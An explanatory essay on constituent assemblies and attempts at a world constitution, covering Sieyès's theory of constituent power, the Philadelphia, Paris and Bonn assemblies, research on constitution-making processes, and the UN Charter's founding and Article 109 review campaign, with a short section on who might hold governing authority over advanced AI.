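# Global constituent assemblies and attempts to draft a world constitution

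## What a constituent assembly is and what a global one would have to do

A constituent assembly meets to write a constitution, whereas a legislature makes ordinary law under an existing one. Conventions and assemblies drafted the first constitutions of the United States and France in the late eighteenth century, and most democracies have since followed some version of the method. From the 1940s onwards, scholars and campaigners tried to apply it to the whole world. An assembly would draft a constitution for humanity, or for a limited part of its affairs, and a new political authority would begin work once enough states or voters had approved the text. A committee at the University of Chicago published one such draft in 1948. World federalists, who believe states should cede limited powers to a democratic world government, especially those over war and weapons, called their own conventions,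 but no world constitution has come into force.

Countries seldom write constitutions in calm times. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) counts at least seven waves of constitution-making since the 1780s and finds that nearly every case was prompted by a crisis, such as an empty treasury, a revolution, a lost war or the end of colonial rule. Sweden's 1974 constitution is a rare exception. Attempts to draft a world constitution fit the pattern, since the first large group of them followed the Second World War and the atomic bomb.

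A founding convention is a constituent assembly that creates a political authority where none existed. The term is best reserved for global bodies. Three other kinds of meeting resemble a founding convention.

Legislatures are the bodies closest to constituent assemblies, because one body can both pass ordinary laws and write a constitution. James Madison wanted a separate convention in 1787 partly because Congress's ordinary business would keep interrupting the work. Members who expect to sit in the future parliament may also, out of self-interest, write a constitution that favours parliaments. *Constituent Assemblies*, by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues, cites Poland in 1921 and France in 1946 as examples, though one contributor, Gabriel Negretto, found no such effect in Latin America's presidential systems. In May 1791 the French assembly barred its own members from the first legislature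 because of this danger. This left a chamber of novices, which the Jacobin clubs easily dominated.

At a treaty conference, delegates speak for governments, usually under instructions, and the treaty binds only the states that later accept it. A constituent assembly claims to act for a people, and its constitution, once in force, binds even those who voted against it. An advisory citizens' assembly claims less authority. Its organisers choose ordinary people by lottery (sortition), and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations that whoever commissioned them can ignore.

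Elster and colleagues consider a constitution genuine only if it limits the government, so either the people who set up a constituent assembly or some of its members must want such limits. By this test, the bodies that adopted Soviet-style constitutions were constituent assemblies in name only.

### Constituent power

Constituent power is the authority to make a constitution, as opposed to the powers a constitution grants. The legal theorist Martin Loughlin ties the idea to two beliefs that spread during the Enlightenment: that political authority comes ultimately from the people, and that a constitution is a human creation.

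The classic statement is *What Is the Third Estate?*, which the French clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès published in January 1789. The collection *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014) contains an English translation. Louis XVI had agreed to summon the Estates-General, an old assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, and the three orders were quarrelling over how it should vote. Sieyès estimated that giving each order one vote would give 200,000 privileged people two thirds of the votes in a country of 26 million. He asked who had the right to settle a dispute about the constitution itself.

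His answer starts from a simplified history of political society. Separate individuals wish to unite, and that wish alone makes them a nation. They then deliberate together and form a common will about their shared needs. When they become too many and too spread out to govern themselves directly, they entrust part of their power to representatives. The representatives cannot change the terms of that trust, because those terms are the only source of their authority. A parliament therefore cannot rewrite its own constitution, just as an agent cannot enlarge his own power of attorney.

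Sieyès therefore argued that the Estates-General could not decide how it should vote, because that would be a vicious circle. Only the nation could decide, and since 26 million people cannot meet in one place, it had to appoint what he called extraordinary representatives, with a special mandate to frame the constitution. They would serve for a limited time and only for that purpose. Within it, no existing procedure would bind them, since the procedures were in dispute.

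Sieyès went further and argued that no constitution can bind the nation itself, because no earlier authority could have imposed one on it and the nation can release itself at any time from a promise it makes to itself. He recognised only natural law as above the nation. This doctrine gives an assembly a great deal of freedom, and assemblies have tended to use it. Elster observes in a later essay that they believe themselves omnipotent once they exist. Sieyès's own position was narrower, since his representatives stood in for the nation only on the constitution.

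He was relaxed about who could convene such a body. When the country is in danger, he wrote, one should ask "who has not such a right?" The king was in the best position to do it, because he could notify everyone, name a meeting place and remove obstacles. But convening the assembly gave him no right to decide what it wrote. This limit is important for global proposals, because the only parties able to convene a serious assembly may also be those whose power it is supposed to limit.

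### The founding problem

The people are supposed to authorise the assembly. But they exist as a body that can vote only under rules that settle who counts as a member, how districts are drawn and what majority is enough. The assembly, or someone acting before it, therefore has to set those rules without the people's authority.

Rousseau had already described a related difficulty in *The Social Contract* (1762), one of character more than legal form. Good laws ask people to give things up now for distant benefits. People learn to do that by living under good laws, which a people at its founding has not yet done, so for the founding to succeed, "the effect would have to become the cause". Rousseau's solution was a legislator, a wise outsider who drafts the laws but has no right to enact them, since only a free vote of the people can do that. Rousseau thought the legislator could neither command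 the people nor explain the plan to them, and that this was why the founders of nations credited their laws to the gods, an option modern conventions do not have.

Sieyès thought he had avoided the circle because he believed the nation existed before any law. He located it in France's 40,000 parishes. Groups of 20 to 30 parishes would elect deputies, larger districts would form provinces, and the provinces would send representatives to the capital. The scheme was practical, but it relied on what the old order had already supplied. The parishes had boundaries, everyone knew roughly who was French, and a royal administration could carry the summons. These inherited conditions made it possible to choose representatives without resolving the logical circle.

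A global assembly has no such inheritance. States keep the electoral registers, where registers exist, and many governments do not allow free elections. It is also open to dispute whether the assembly should represent nations or individuals. Sieyès compared nations to individuals in a state of nature, with no common authority over them. On that view, the nations are the parties that unite, and each might claim an equal vote. If the parties are individual people, seats should be allocated by population. India and China together would have about one per cent of the votes under the first rule and about a third under the second. With one delegate for every ten million people, the assembly would have about 820 members, compared with roughly 1,200 in the French assembly of 1789. About half of the United Nations' member states would have too few people for a seat of their own.

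One reply to the founding problem is to have each person take part in two roles. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed this for the European Union, with the same individuals founding it both as its future citizens and as citizens of their existing states, so that neither role overrides the other. Niesen's *Constituent power in global constitutionalism* takes the European case as evidence that constituent power need not stay within the nation state. The evidence is encouraging, but the Union had a long head start on the world as a whole, because it grew out of treaties among neighbouring states and had built up common courts and a common citizenship along the way.

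*Populist constitutionalism and constituent power* argues, more radically, that when a constitution's preamble invokes "the people", whom the constitution is for matters more than the story of who made it. On this view, a constitution adopted for a people must broadly serve that people's interests. A doubtful origin, which most constitutions have, then becomes much less of a problem. But this standard creates a difficulty for anyone who wants a convention, because a benevolent ruler could claim to meet it without consulting anyone. Somebody would also still have to judge whether the people's interests had in fact been served.

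A third reply relies on ratification, the approval by states, legislatures or voters that brings a draft into force. If the public later approves the text, the drafters need no authority of their own, much like Rousseau's legislator. This is probably the most useful of the three replies in practice, but it mostly shifts the problem to the rules for ratification, because somebody has to decide who votes on the draft and how many votes are enough.

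### What a convention could create

Founders also have to choose how strong the new authority will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a federation as a system in which a constitution divides authority between a centre and territorial units, and neither side can change the division alone. In a federation such as the United States or Germany, the centre can make law for citizens directly, without going through the member governments.

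A confederation has a weaker centre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its members can typically leave legally, the centre has only the authority they delegate to it, and they can veto many of its decisions. The usual example is the United States under the Articles of Confederation, before 1789.

A treaty organisation, such as the United Nations or the International Atomic Energy Agency, is a body that states set up by agreement for stated purposes. It has the powers its treaty lists, and it depends on its members for money and, above all, for force. It differs most clearly from a world federation when a member wants to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A world federation would not allow its members to withdraw, so it would need some way to keep them in.

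### Five questions for every case

Upstream constraints are limits placed on an assembly before it starts to deliberate, usually by its convener or those who choose its members. Downstream constraints arise because someone else must ratify what the assembly produces.

Elster (2015) divides constitution-making into stages, from convening the assembly and selecting its members to drafting the text and, in some cases, ratifying it. Four of the five questions below follow these stages. The fifth concerns force, which a global assembly, unlike many national ones, cannot take for granted.

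1. Who convened it? The convener decides that the assembly will meet and sets its terms. Anyone may issue a call, as Sieyès thought, but a call that governments ignore tends to bring together people who already agree with it.
2. Who chose the members? Governments, legislatures, voters or a lottery may do so, and some members simply appoint themselves. Elster points out that the body that convenes an assembly is often different from the one that selects its delegates, so an assembly may have two creators who want different things.
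3. What could it decide? Its task may be a complete constitution, a revision of an old one, or advice. The formal mandate is only part of the answer, since some assemblies have exceeded theirs and prevailed.
4. Who had to ratify? Much depends on how many approvals are enough, and on whether the bodies that stand to lose power have a veto.
5. Who held the means of enforcement? A new national constitution usually takes over courts, tax offices and an army that are already running. A world constitution would take over nothing unless states handed it over.

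### Authority over advanced AI

These questions have acquired a new application. Suppose that one state, a coalition of states or a company came to control the most capable AI systems. Or suppose that a coalition had enforced a halt, meaning a stop to the development of more capable systems that others could not simply ignore. Such a holder would have authority of a kind over everyone, and most of the world would have had no part in granting it. That authority would consist of four powers:

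- Licensing training runs. A training run is the long computation, often on many thousands of specialised chips, that produces a new AI model. The licensing body would decide which runs need permission and on what conditions, and it could refuse.
- Inspecting computing power and models. Inspectors would count chips, visit data centres and test finished systems, partly to check on licensed developers and partly to find runs that nobody had declared.
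- Enforcing a halt. This would have to reach countries that never agreed to it. The means run from cutting off the supply of chips to seizing hardware and, at the extreme, military action.
- Deciding when and how to resume. Someone would have to say what evidence of safety is enough, who may then build more capable systems, and who shares in the benefits.

The first two powers look like work for a technical agency, and a treaty organisation might manage them. Enforcing a halt requires force, which states now hold. The decision to resume is the most political of the four because it would settle what risks all of humanity runs and for whose benefit. The case for asking a constituent body is therefore strongest here, but this is also the power that a holder would have most reason to keep. Could a global founding convention take that authority from a holder who may have convened the assembly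 and would still control the chips, the models and the means of enforcement when the assembly finished its work?

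## How conveners and ratifiers constrain an assembly: Philadelphia, Paris and Bonn

Most modern constituent assemblies have worked under few constraints. Elster built his theory on three that began with many: the Federal Convention at Philadelphia in 1787, the French assembly of 1789, and the West German assembly that met at Bonn in 1948–49. In each case, others had convened the delegates, given them instructions and claimed a say in the result. Each assembly disregarded some of its instructions, though the delegates at Bonn had less freedom to do so.

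### Philadelphia, 1787

The Continental Congress, which ran the loose American confederation, convened the Federal Convention and instructed it to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation. State legislatures chose the delegates, except in South Carolina, where the legislature left the choice to the governor, and Rhode Island, which sent nobody. Some states also gave their delegates orders. Delaware's delegates had to insist on an equal vote for every state, an instruction they had requested themselves, presumably because a negotiator under orders is harder to pressure.

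The Articles allowed amendments only if Congress and all thirteen state legislatures agreed. The Convention ignored its instructions on three points:

- It wrote an entirely new constitution.
- It sent the text to specially elected conventions in the states, bypassing the legislatures.
- It required the approval of nine states instead of all thirteen.

The choice of ratifiers mattered because the state legislatures stood to lose power under the new constitution. But the delegates still needed the states' approval in some form, so they could not ignore the states' interests when drafting the text.

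### Paris, 1789

Louis XVI convened the Estates-General, and the three estates elected their deputies. The king gave the Third Estate, the commoners, as many deputies as the clergy and nobility together. He also let parish priests, rather than bishops, represent the clergy. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) cites this second decision as a miscalculation. Many priests had more in common with the commoners than with their bishops, and some joined the Third Estate in June 1789 as it turned the Estates-General into a single national assembly.

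Many deputies had come with instructions to vote by estate and to support an absolute royal veto, which would have let the king block any law permanently. The assembly set both instructions aside, voting by head and giving the king only the power to delay laws. Sieyès justified this by arguing that deputies form a common will by "proposing, listening, concerting, changing one's opinion", which they cannot do if their electors have already decided for them.

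Louis also claimed a veto over the constitution, and he was certain to use it unless the text gave him a veto over laws. This was formally a severe downstream constraint, but its force depended on the loyalty of his soldiers. When he moved more troops towards Versailles in early July, the Comte de Mirabeau, one of the assembly's leading speakers, warned publicly that the soldiers might side with the people. Elster calls this warning self-fulfilling, because saying in public that the troops were unreliable may have helped to make them so.

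The king offered to move the assembly to Noyon or Soissons, well away from the troops. The deputies could not accept, because the move would also have taken them away from the Paris crowds, their own source of force. They decided to ask him again to withdraw the soldiers. The Bastille fell the next day, and he agreed to withdraw them. In September 1791 he accepted a constitution without an absolute veto.

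### Bonn, 1948–49

The conveners at Bonn were much stronger. The United States, Britain and France occupied western Germany and decided that an assembly would meet. The legislatures of the German states chose its members, and the Allies required each state's number of members to be proportional to its population. The Allies also insisted that the constitution leave most powers with the states, because they feared a strong central government might become authoritarian again. They reserved the right to approve the text before it went to a referendum.

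The German framers replaced the referendum with ratification by the state legislatures. They also resisted some of the Allies' demands for decentralisation. Elster attributes their success mainly to the communist coup in Prague in February 1948, which changed what the Allies feared most. The framers argued that communists would use a referendum campaign to spread propaganda, and that a very decentralised Germany would be easy for them to take over. Disagreements among the Allies and Britain's wish to stop paying for the occupation also helped the framers.

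These were good arguments to put to the Allies, but the framers had little to fall back on if they failed. The Allies had troops in the country and a right of approval that nobody could override. They had also defeated, rather than led, the regime whose failure had made a new constitution necessary. This probably explains why the framers won only in part.

Occupiers seem to have a modest influence on constitutions. Ginsburg and colleagues report a study of 42 constitutions adopted under occupation or soon afterwards. On average, these were moderately more similar to the main occupier's own constitution than other constitutions were. The resemblance varied a good deal. Japan's 1946 constitution had some similarity to the American one, while Iraq's 2005 constitution had very little.

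### Why assemblies tend to win

Elster describes the relation between an assembly and its creators with two opposing slogans, "Let the kingmaker beware of the king" and "Let the king beware of the kingmaker". The king is the assembly, and the kingmakers are those who convened it and chose its members. In his three cases, the assemblies mostly prevailed over their creators.

Elster's explanation is that people do not call a constituent assembly when the existing regime works well. The old regime is part of the problem the delegates have come to solve, so its instructions carry little weight with them. He also concludes that a constraint an assembly can ignore was never really a constraint, and that an assembly can ignore the rules for ratification just as it can ignore its other instructions. His later *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* states more generally that conveners and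 selectors "rarely succeed" in imposing their preferences.

The rule comes from Western cases and has clear exceptions elsewhere. In Nigeria, a military council reserved the final edit of a draft constitution and, as Ginsburg and colleagues recount, struck out a clause that would have let the courts punish people who took part in a coup. Myanmar's military rulers picked both the drafters and the deliberative body for the 2008 constitution. People who had no part in creating an assembly can also take decisions away from it. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* gives the example of Nepal, where informal bargaining largely bypassed the assembly before the 2015 constitution.

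Elster's rule seems to hold best when the convener lacks both legitimacy and dependable force. Congress in 1787 had little power to coerce anyone, and Louis XVI could not rely on his army. The Nigerian and Burmese officers had no more legitimacy than Louis, but their soldiers followed orders.

### Why the ratification threshold matters

Requiring ratification by nine states instead of thirteen greatly improved the constitution's chances. If each state independently accepts with probability 0.9, the chance that all thirteen accept is 0.9^13, or about 0.25, so even a text that is very popular everywhere would fail about three times out of four.

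Under the nine-state rule, the constitution fails only if five or more states refuse. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four refusals are about 0.254, 0.367, 0.245, 0.100 and 0.028. These add up to 0.994, so the constitution passes more than 99 per cent of the time. The chance of passing also differs widely between the two rules for less popular texts.

| Chance that each state accepts | All 13 accept | At least 9 accept |
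|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 65% |
| 80% | 5% | 90% |
| 90% | 25% | 99% |
| 95% | 51% | over 99.9% |

Unanimity becomes still harder as the number of ratifiers grows. The United Nations has 193 members. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 14 per cent.

In reality, states do not decide independently, for at least three reasons. The first is that they are all judging the same text, so a serious flaw may put off many of them at once. If every state reacted in the same way, a text with a 90 per cent chance of ratification in one state would have the same chance under either rule, and the threshold would make no difference. Real cases lie somewhere in between, so the table exaggerates the gap.

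States also consider whether others have ratified. Ten states had ratified by the time New York's convention voted in July 1788, so New York had to decide whether to stay outside a union that was going ahead anyway. North Carolina and Rhode Island did stay out, and joined only after the new government had started work.

The third reason is that the threshold affects how states bargain. Under unanimity, any one state can hold out for concessions, whereas under the nine-state rule, a state that holds out may be left behind. Opponents of the constitution still bargained under the lower threshold, using the ratification debates to secure agreement on a bill of rights, which made the text easier to accept.

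The framers at Bonn also did not require unanimous ratification. The Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, needed approval from only two thirds of the states, so it took effect in Bavaria even though Bavaria's parliament voted against it.

### Interest, passion and reason

In Elster's theory, an assembly's decisions depend on its members' motives as well as the constraints on it. He distinguishes three kinds of motive.

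Interests may be personal, group or institutional. Personal interest usually plays a small part, though there are blatant cases. At Philadelphia, Oliver Ellsworth, who owned federal debt but no state debt, argued that the new government should take over only federal debts. Group interest is much more powerful. The small states demanded equality in the Senate, and the slave states demanded protection for slavery. Institutional interest leads a body that helps write a constitution to give itself a large role. Elster's example is Napoleon's senate, which in 1814 drafted a constitution with strong powers and lavish economic privileges for the sitting senators. The public was so indignant that Louis XVIII could defeat the plan.

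Passions may be sudden or long-standing. On the night of 4 August 1789, the French deputies abolished feudal privileges, partly because they feared for their castles and families. The deputies then began to act out of resentment. When a bishop proposed ending exclusive hunting rights, the Duc du Châtelet told his neighbours, "he takes our hunting, I'll take his tithe", and proposed abolishing the church's tithe. Ethnic prejudice is a long-standing passion, and Elster believes it shaped Bulgaria's 1991 constitution, in which the majority adopted illiberal provisions that disadvantaged the Turkish-speaking minority.

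Elster uses "reason" to mean an impartial concern for the common good or for individual rights. Some framers have acted on it against their own interests. Madison favoured electing the president by popular vote even though this would have weakened his own region, the South, because its slaves could not vote. Germany's Social Democrats wrote votes for women into the 1919 constitution knowing that it would hurt them at the polls. Václav Havel insisted on proportional voting for Czechoslovakia's constituent assembly in 1990, although a majority system would have given his movement a sweeping victory. The communists who won seats under the proportional system did much to wreck the assembly's work.

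It is often hard to tell reason from interest, because self-interested delegates also appeal to the public good. Large parties defend majority voting as a source of stable government, and small parties defend proportional voting as fair representation. This pretence somewhat limits what delegates can ask for. A delegate who has invoked a principle will find it awkward to drop it, and a proposal that suits its author too perfectly will convince nobody. For example, some framers who wanted to restrict the vote to the rich proposed a literacy test instead, which also excluded a few rich people and let in some poor ones.

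Elster originally thought that a good process should keep out interest and passion as far as possible, but he has since softened this view. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he accepts that groups may legitimately defend their interests if others can do the same. When Catholics and Protestants want different things, for example, there may be no public interest that stands above both. He also acknowledges that passion can give people the energy to break with the past.

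### Crisis and constitution-making

Elster draws two paradoxes from the link he sees between crisis and constitution-making. A constitution should last for generations, so drafters ought to write it calmly, but they usually start work in circumstances that encourage fear, anger and threats. Yet without a crisis, they may never finish. He cites Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where reform stalled because nothing forced the parties to agree.

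The link between crisis and constitution-making is weaker in a larger sample. Ginsburg and colleagues report that only about half of new constitutions follow within three years of a war, coup, economic or domestic crisis, change of regime or change of territory. Governments under no great pressure wrote many of the others. Communist states, for instance, often wrote a new constitution when a new leader took over. Crisis may still be necessary when those in power have to give some of it up, which are the cases that interested Elster most.

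### Arguing, bargaining and secrecy

Delegates who want different things can try to persuade one another, which Elster calls arguing, or they can use threats and promises, which he calls bargaining. Some bargaining relies on votes alone. In August 1789 three radical French deputies offered the moderate leader Jean-Joseph Mounier an absolute royal veto and a second chamber. Their demands in return included that the king give up his right to dissolve the assembly. Mounier refused, and then lost on both the veto and the second chamber. By his own account he would not trade on a matter of principle, though later historians thought he simply expected to win.

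Bargainers can also invoke forces outside the hall. At Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states broke up the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered a few days later that the country had to be united: "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." Both sides then retreated by presenting their threats as warnings about what was likely to happen. Poland's communist government did much the same in 1989. It warned the opposition that the Soviets might intervene if reform went too far, an outcome neither side wanted, but avoided using intervention as a threat.

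Promises are harder to enforce in a constituent assembly than in a parliament, because the members may never need one another's votes again. At Philadelphia, the large states accepted equal representation in the Senate on condition that it could neither introduce nor amend bills on taxes and spending, but the Convention later let the Senate amend them. At Bonn, the premier of Bavaria persuaded the Social Democrats to support an upper house representing the state governments in return for concessions that, according to a historian quoted by Elster, were "subsequently all but abandoned".

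Much also depends on whether an assembly debates in public. The Philadelphia delegates met behind closed doors. Madison later explained that delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to keep it, and he believed that open debates would have produced no constitution. His notes record delegates changing their minds and bargaining very hard. The French assembly debated before an audience, and its speakers always appealed to the public interest. In records of about twenty thousand pages, Elster has found no deputy who publicly changed his mind, though he grants that he may have missed some.

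Publicity also frightened deputies in Paris. Radicals demanded roll-call votes, and lists of those who had voted against the radicals then circulated in the city. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat the second chamber and the absolute veto.

From this he infers that secrecy improves argument but also makes selfish deals easier. Publicity discourages such deals but encourages grandstanding. The mechanisms are plausible, but two cases are too few to prove them. The French assembly was also many times larger than the American one, most of its speakers read from prepared texts, and it met within reach of angry crowds in Paris.

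He advises combining closed committees with open plenary debates, roughly as Spain did in 1978. He would also have the assembly meet away from the capital, with no troops nearby, and give it a deadline so that nobody can win by stalling. Germany's framers met at Weimar in 1919 to avoid the fighting in Berlin. Ecuador's framers worked in a small village in 2007–08, behind police roadblocks that few visitors could pass.

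### Does the process change the result?

Elster's cases suggest how a process might affect a constitution, but they cannot show how often it does. Ginsburg and colleagues studied that question using data on 460 of the 806 national constitutions that came into being between 1789 and 2005.

They first tested whether parliaments that write constitutions really do favour themselves, which is one of Elster's main reasons for wanting a separate assembly. They scored each constitution on 21 possible powers of the legislature, so that a text containing all of them would score 1 and a text containing none would score 0. They then compared the averages according to who had led the process:

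- specially elected assemblies that then disbanded: 0.38
- ordinary legislatures: 0.37
- presidents, monarchs and other executives: 0.30

The small difference between assemblies and legislatures was not statistically significant. The lower score for executives was significant, even when the researchers allowed for changes over time. On this evidence executives favour themselves, unlike legislatures.

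A tradition of strong parliaments cannot explain why the legislatures scored no higher than the assemblies. Countries with that tradition may be more likely both to let parliament write the constitution and to give it wide powers, but this would have raised the legislatures' score. A stronger objection is that members of a special assembly may also hope to sit in the next parliament. The study also measures only what the texts say, and a legislature may have less power in practice. In *Empirical Self-Dealing in Constitution-Making*, Schnelle criticises the earlier tests for small samples and weak methods, and uses data on all 711 constitution-making processes in independent states from 1789 to 2024.

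Ginsburg and colleagues also found that constitutions put to a popular vote were more likely to contain almost every category of right and to provide for universal suffrage and a secret ballot. They do not conclude that referendums cause these differences. Leaders who have already agreed among themselves to democratise may choose both a referendum and a generous list of rights. Referendums also do not always restrain the people in charge. Military regimes adopted 92 of the constitutions in the sample and put 47 of them to a vote.

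Later studies of what happens after a constitution takes effect disagree about the role of ordinary citizens. In *When Talk Trumps Text*, Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015) examined 138 constitutions from 118 countries between 1974 and 2011, rating public participation separately for drafting, debate and ratification. More participation was associated with higher levels of democracy later, and participation in drafting had by far the largest effect.

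This contradicts Elster, who has argued for an hourglass-shaped process, with wide public involvement at the start and at ratification, and a narrow, sheltered drafting stage in between. If Eisenstadt and colleagues are right, a referendum at the end cannot make up for shutting the public out earlier. However, democracy is hard to measure. It rose after 73 of the new constitutions according to one widely used index, but after only 51 according to another.

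Other researchers put more weight on inclusion, meaning that rival political groups take part and have real influence. In *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021) used data on constitutions from 1900 to 2015 to compare changes in democracy after different kinds of constitution-making, which helps separate the effect of the process from existing differences between countries. Liberal democracy improved when the constitution came from an agreement among political elites with different bases of support, since each side had reason to want protection from whoever governed next. The benefit was largest in the early years, while the groups that had made the agreement still balanced one another, but governments could later go back on it.

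Schnelle (2026) reached a similar conclusion about whether governments obey their constitutions. He statistically matched constitution-making processes that took place in similar conditions and found that including rival parties improved respect for constitutional rights. Mass participation mattered less than he had expected. Eisenstadt's *Being There Is Half the Battle* also reports gains in democracy where many groups took part but few citizens did, as in Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014.

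Mass participation may achieve little, partly because drafters do not have to use what the public sends them. Hudson, in *The Veil of Participation*, traced public input in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland and found that it had limited potential to change the text. Strong parties were especially unlikely to take it up because they arrived with their own positions.

On balance, the newer evidence favours inclusion over mass participation, but the studies measure different outcomes and do not settle the matter. For a global convention, this would make including rival powers more important than consulting large numbers of people. Including them would also make agreement harder to reach, because any of them might walk out.

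The large datasets also cover only constitutions that countries adopted and leave out drafts that failed, which is a serious limit for anyone interested in a world constitution. Failure is common. According to ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building* (2025), several countries attempted a complete overhaul that year, but only Guinea, which was under military rule, adopted a new constitution. In the Gambia, a draft failed in the National Assembly after disputes over presidential term limits and complaints that the government had not consulted widely enough. Studies of successful processes can show which ones led to better government, but not which are most likely to get a constitution adopted.

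## The founding of the United Nations and the failed plan for atomic control, 1945–1946

One global founding text, the United Nations Charter, was ratified. Fifty states sent delegates to San Francisco in April 1945. They signed the Charter on 26 June, and it came into force on 24 October. The delegates represented governments, so the meeting was formally a treaty conference, but no other meeting has come closer to a successful global founding convention. It was also an exception to Elster's rule that assemblies tend to prevail over their creators. The conveners, who had almost won a world war, controlled the terms from the first draft to the last ratification.

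### How the great powers set the terms

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, joined in a later round by China, drafted the outline of the new organisation in late 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. They left open how the Security Council would vote. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Stalin and Churchill agreed that each permanent member could veto any substantive decision, except that a party to a dispute had to abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully. France later became the fifth permanent member.

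The three leaders also chose the date, the host country and the states to invite. Only states that had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March could expect an invitation, and Turkey and Egypt declared war in late February to qualify. Bellion-Jourdan (2026) points out in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* that the defeated countries had no seat and that most of the world was still under colonial rule.

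These were strong upstream constraints, and the smaller states attacked the most important of them, the veto. Their leading speaker, Australia's foreign minister Herbert Evatt, was willing to let a great power block the use of force. He objected that a great power with no part in a dispute could also stop the Council from trying to settle it peacefully, as *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* reported to the acting prime minister. In May, Australia's Department of External Affairs (1945) told its diplomats that the delegation wanted to confine the veto to enforcement.

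The great powers replied that without the veto there would be no organisation. By his own account, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft in committee to show the delegates what defeating the veto would mean. Opponents also needed a two-thirds majority to amend the voting formula agreed at Yalta. Before the vote, Evatt predicted in *Evatt to Chifley* that most countries would yield "under great pressure" and hope for improvement later.

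The committee voted in the early hours of 13 June. Evatt cabled the result home within minutes: 10 for, 20 against, 15 abstentions and 5 absent (Evatt 1945, *Evatt to Chifley*). New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba voted with Australia. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, although they had declared support for Australia's general position.

Evatt called the vote "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his view. Pressure probably explains many of the abstentions. But even if every abstaining and absent delegation had voted for the amendment, it would have failed with 30 votes out of 50, or 60 per cent, so Australia also needed to win over some of the 20 opponents.

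The smaller states did better on other matters. In a press statement at the end of the conference, Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Makin*, counted 38 substantial Australian amendments and reported that 26 had succeeded in full or in principle, or had become unnecessary. This was a politician's own count, and "in principle" is a broad category. The University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* is bleaker, reporting that the smaller states generally failed to restrict the veto, strengthen the General Assembly or give it the power to interpret the Charter. Both accounts can be true if the great powers gave way readily on everything except their own position.

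The ratification rules also protected that position. Under Article 110, the Charter would come into force once the five permanent members and a majority of the other 46 signatories, at least 24 states, had ratified it. The requirement for ordinary states was therefore something like Philadelphia's nine-state rule, but ratification by the five great powers still had to be unanimous.

One argument for this arrangement was that the UN needed American membership. The League of Nations, its predecessor, had suffered badly because the American Senate refused to let the country join. In July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, which it would hardly have done if the Council could have ordered American troops into action against American wishes.

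### Changing the Charter

Under Article 108, in Chapter XVIII of the Charter, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Once in force, it binds every member, even those that opposed it. In this respect the Charter resembles a constitution more than an ordinary treaty, though no amendment can bind a permanent member against its will.

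Amending the UN Charter now requires ratification by two thirds of the 193 members, or 129, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. If each of the five independently had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying an amendment, the chance that all five would ratify it would be only 59 per cent, however much support it had elsewhere. At 70 per cent each, the chance would be 17 per cent.

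Permanent members do sometimes give way. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, cites the General Assembly's decision in December 1963 to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified it by August 1965. Ryan attributes this to decolonisation, which had brought in many new members whose goodwill the great powers wanted. He acknowledges that the example is limited because the enlargement did not change the veto. No Charter amendment has ever taken a power away from the five.

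Article 109, which provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter, was a concession to the states that had lost the argument over the veto. John Foster Dulles, a member of the American delegation, later acknowledged that the Charter would not have won acceptance without a chance to review it "in the light of experience". Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026), an advocate's article that quotes him, describes a bargain under which a conference would meet within ten years. The Charter required only that, if no conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session in 1955, a proposal to hold one would automatically go on the agenda. Approval would then need only a simple majority in the Assembly and the votes of any seven Security Council members.

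In November 1955 the Assembly resolved that the proposed conference "shall be held at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to recommend a date. The Council agreed to the conference in December. The Soviet Union voted against it but had no veto over this decision. Bellion-Jourdan recounts that the Assembly repeatedly concluded that the time was not right, and that the committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s.

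He argues that governments concentrated too much on the veto and the Cold War and too little on designing a workable negotiation. A simpler explanation, which seems at least as good, is that governments had little reason to spend years on a conference whose results the Soviet Union could block. It had failed to block the decision to meet, but anything the conference recommended would need ratification by all five permanent members.

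The idea of a conference to review the Charter has recently revived. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in November 2024, and campaigners launched the Article 109 Coalition in September 2025 with support from a Swedish foundation, as the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* reports. Kazakhstan and the Gambia endorsed the idea that month, and Romania did so in 2026. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the Assembly votes for a conference in 2027 and the conference opens in 2030.

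That vote would now need the support of 129 members of the Assembly and any nine of the Council. The campaign often cites the 148 countries that called for UN reform in September 2025, but only a handful of governments have publicly asked for a conference.

Ryan supports a conference while accepting that it may never change the Charter. More than 140 of today's members were not among the founders, and a conference would give each of them one vote in reviewing the text. It could also adopt declarations that need no ratification, such as one reaffirming the neglected rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from certain votes. Some governments fear that others would use a conference to weaken commitments on human rights. The ratification rule would probably prevent that in the Charter itself, though not in a declaration.

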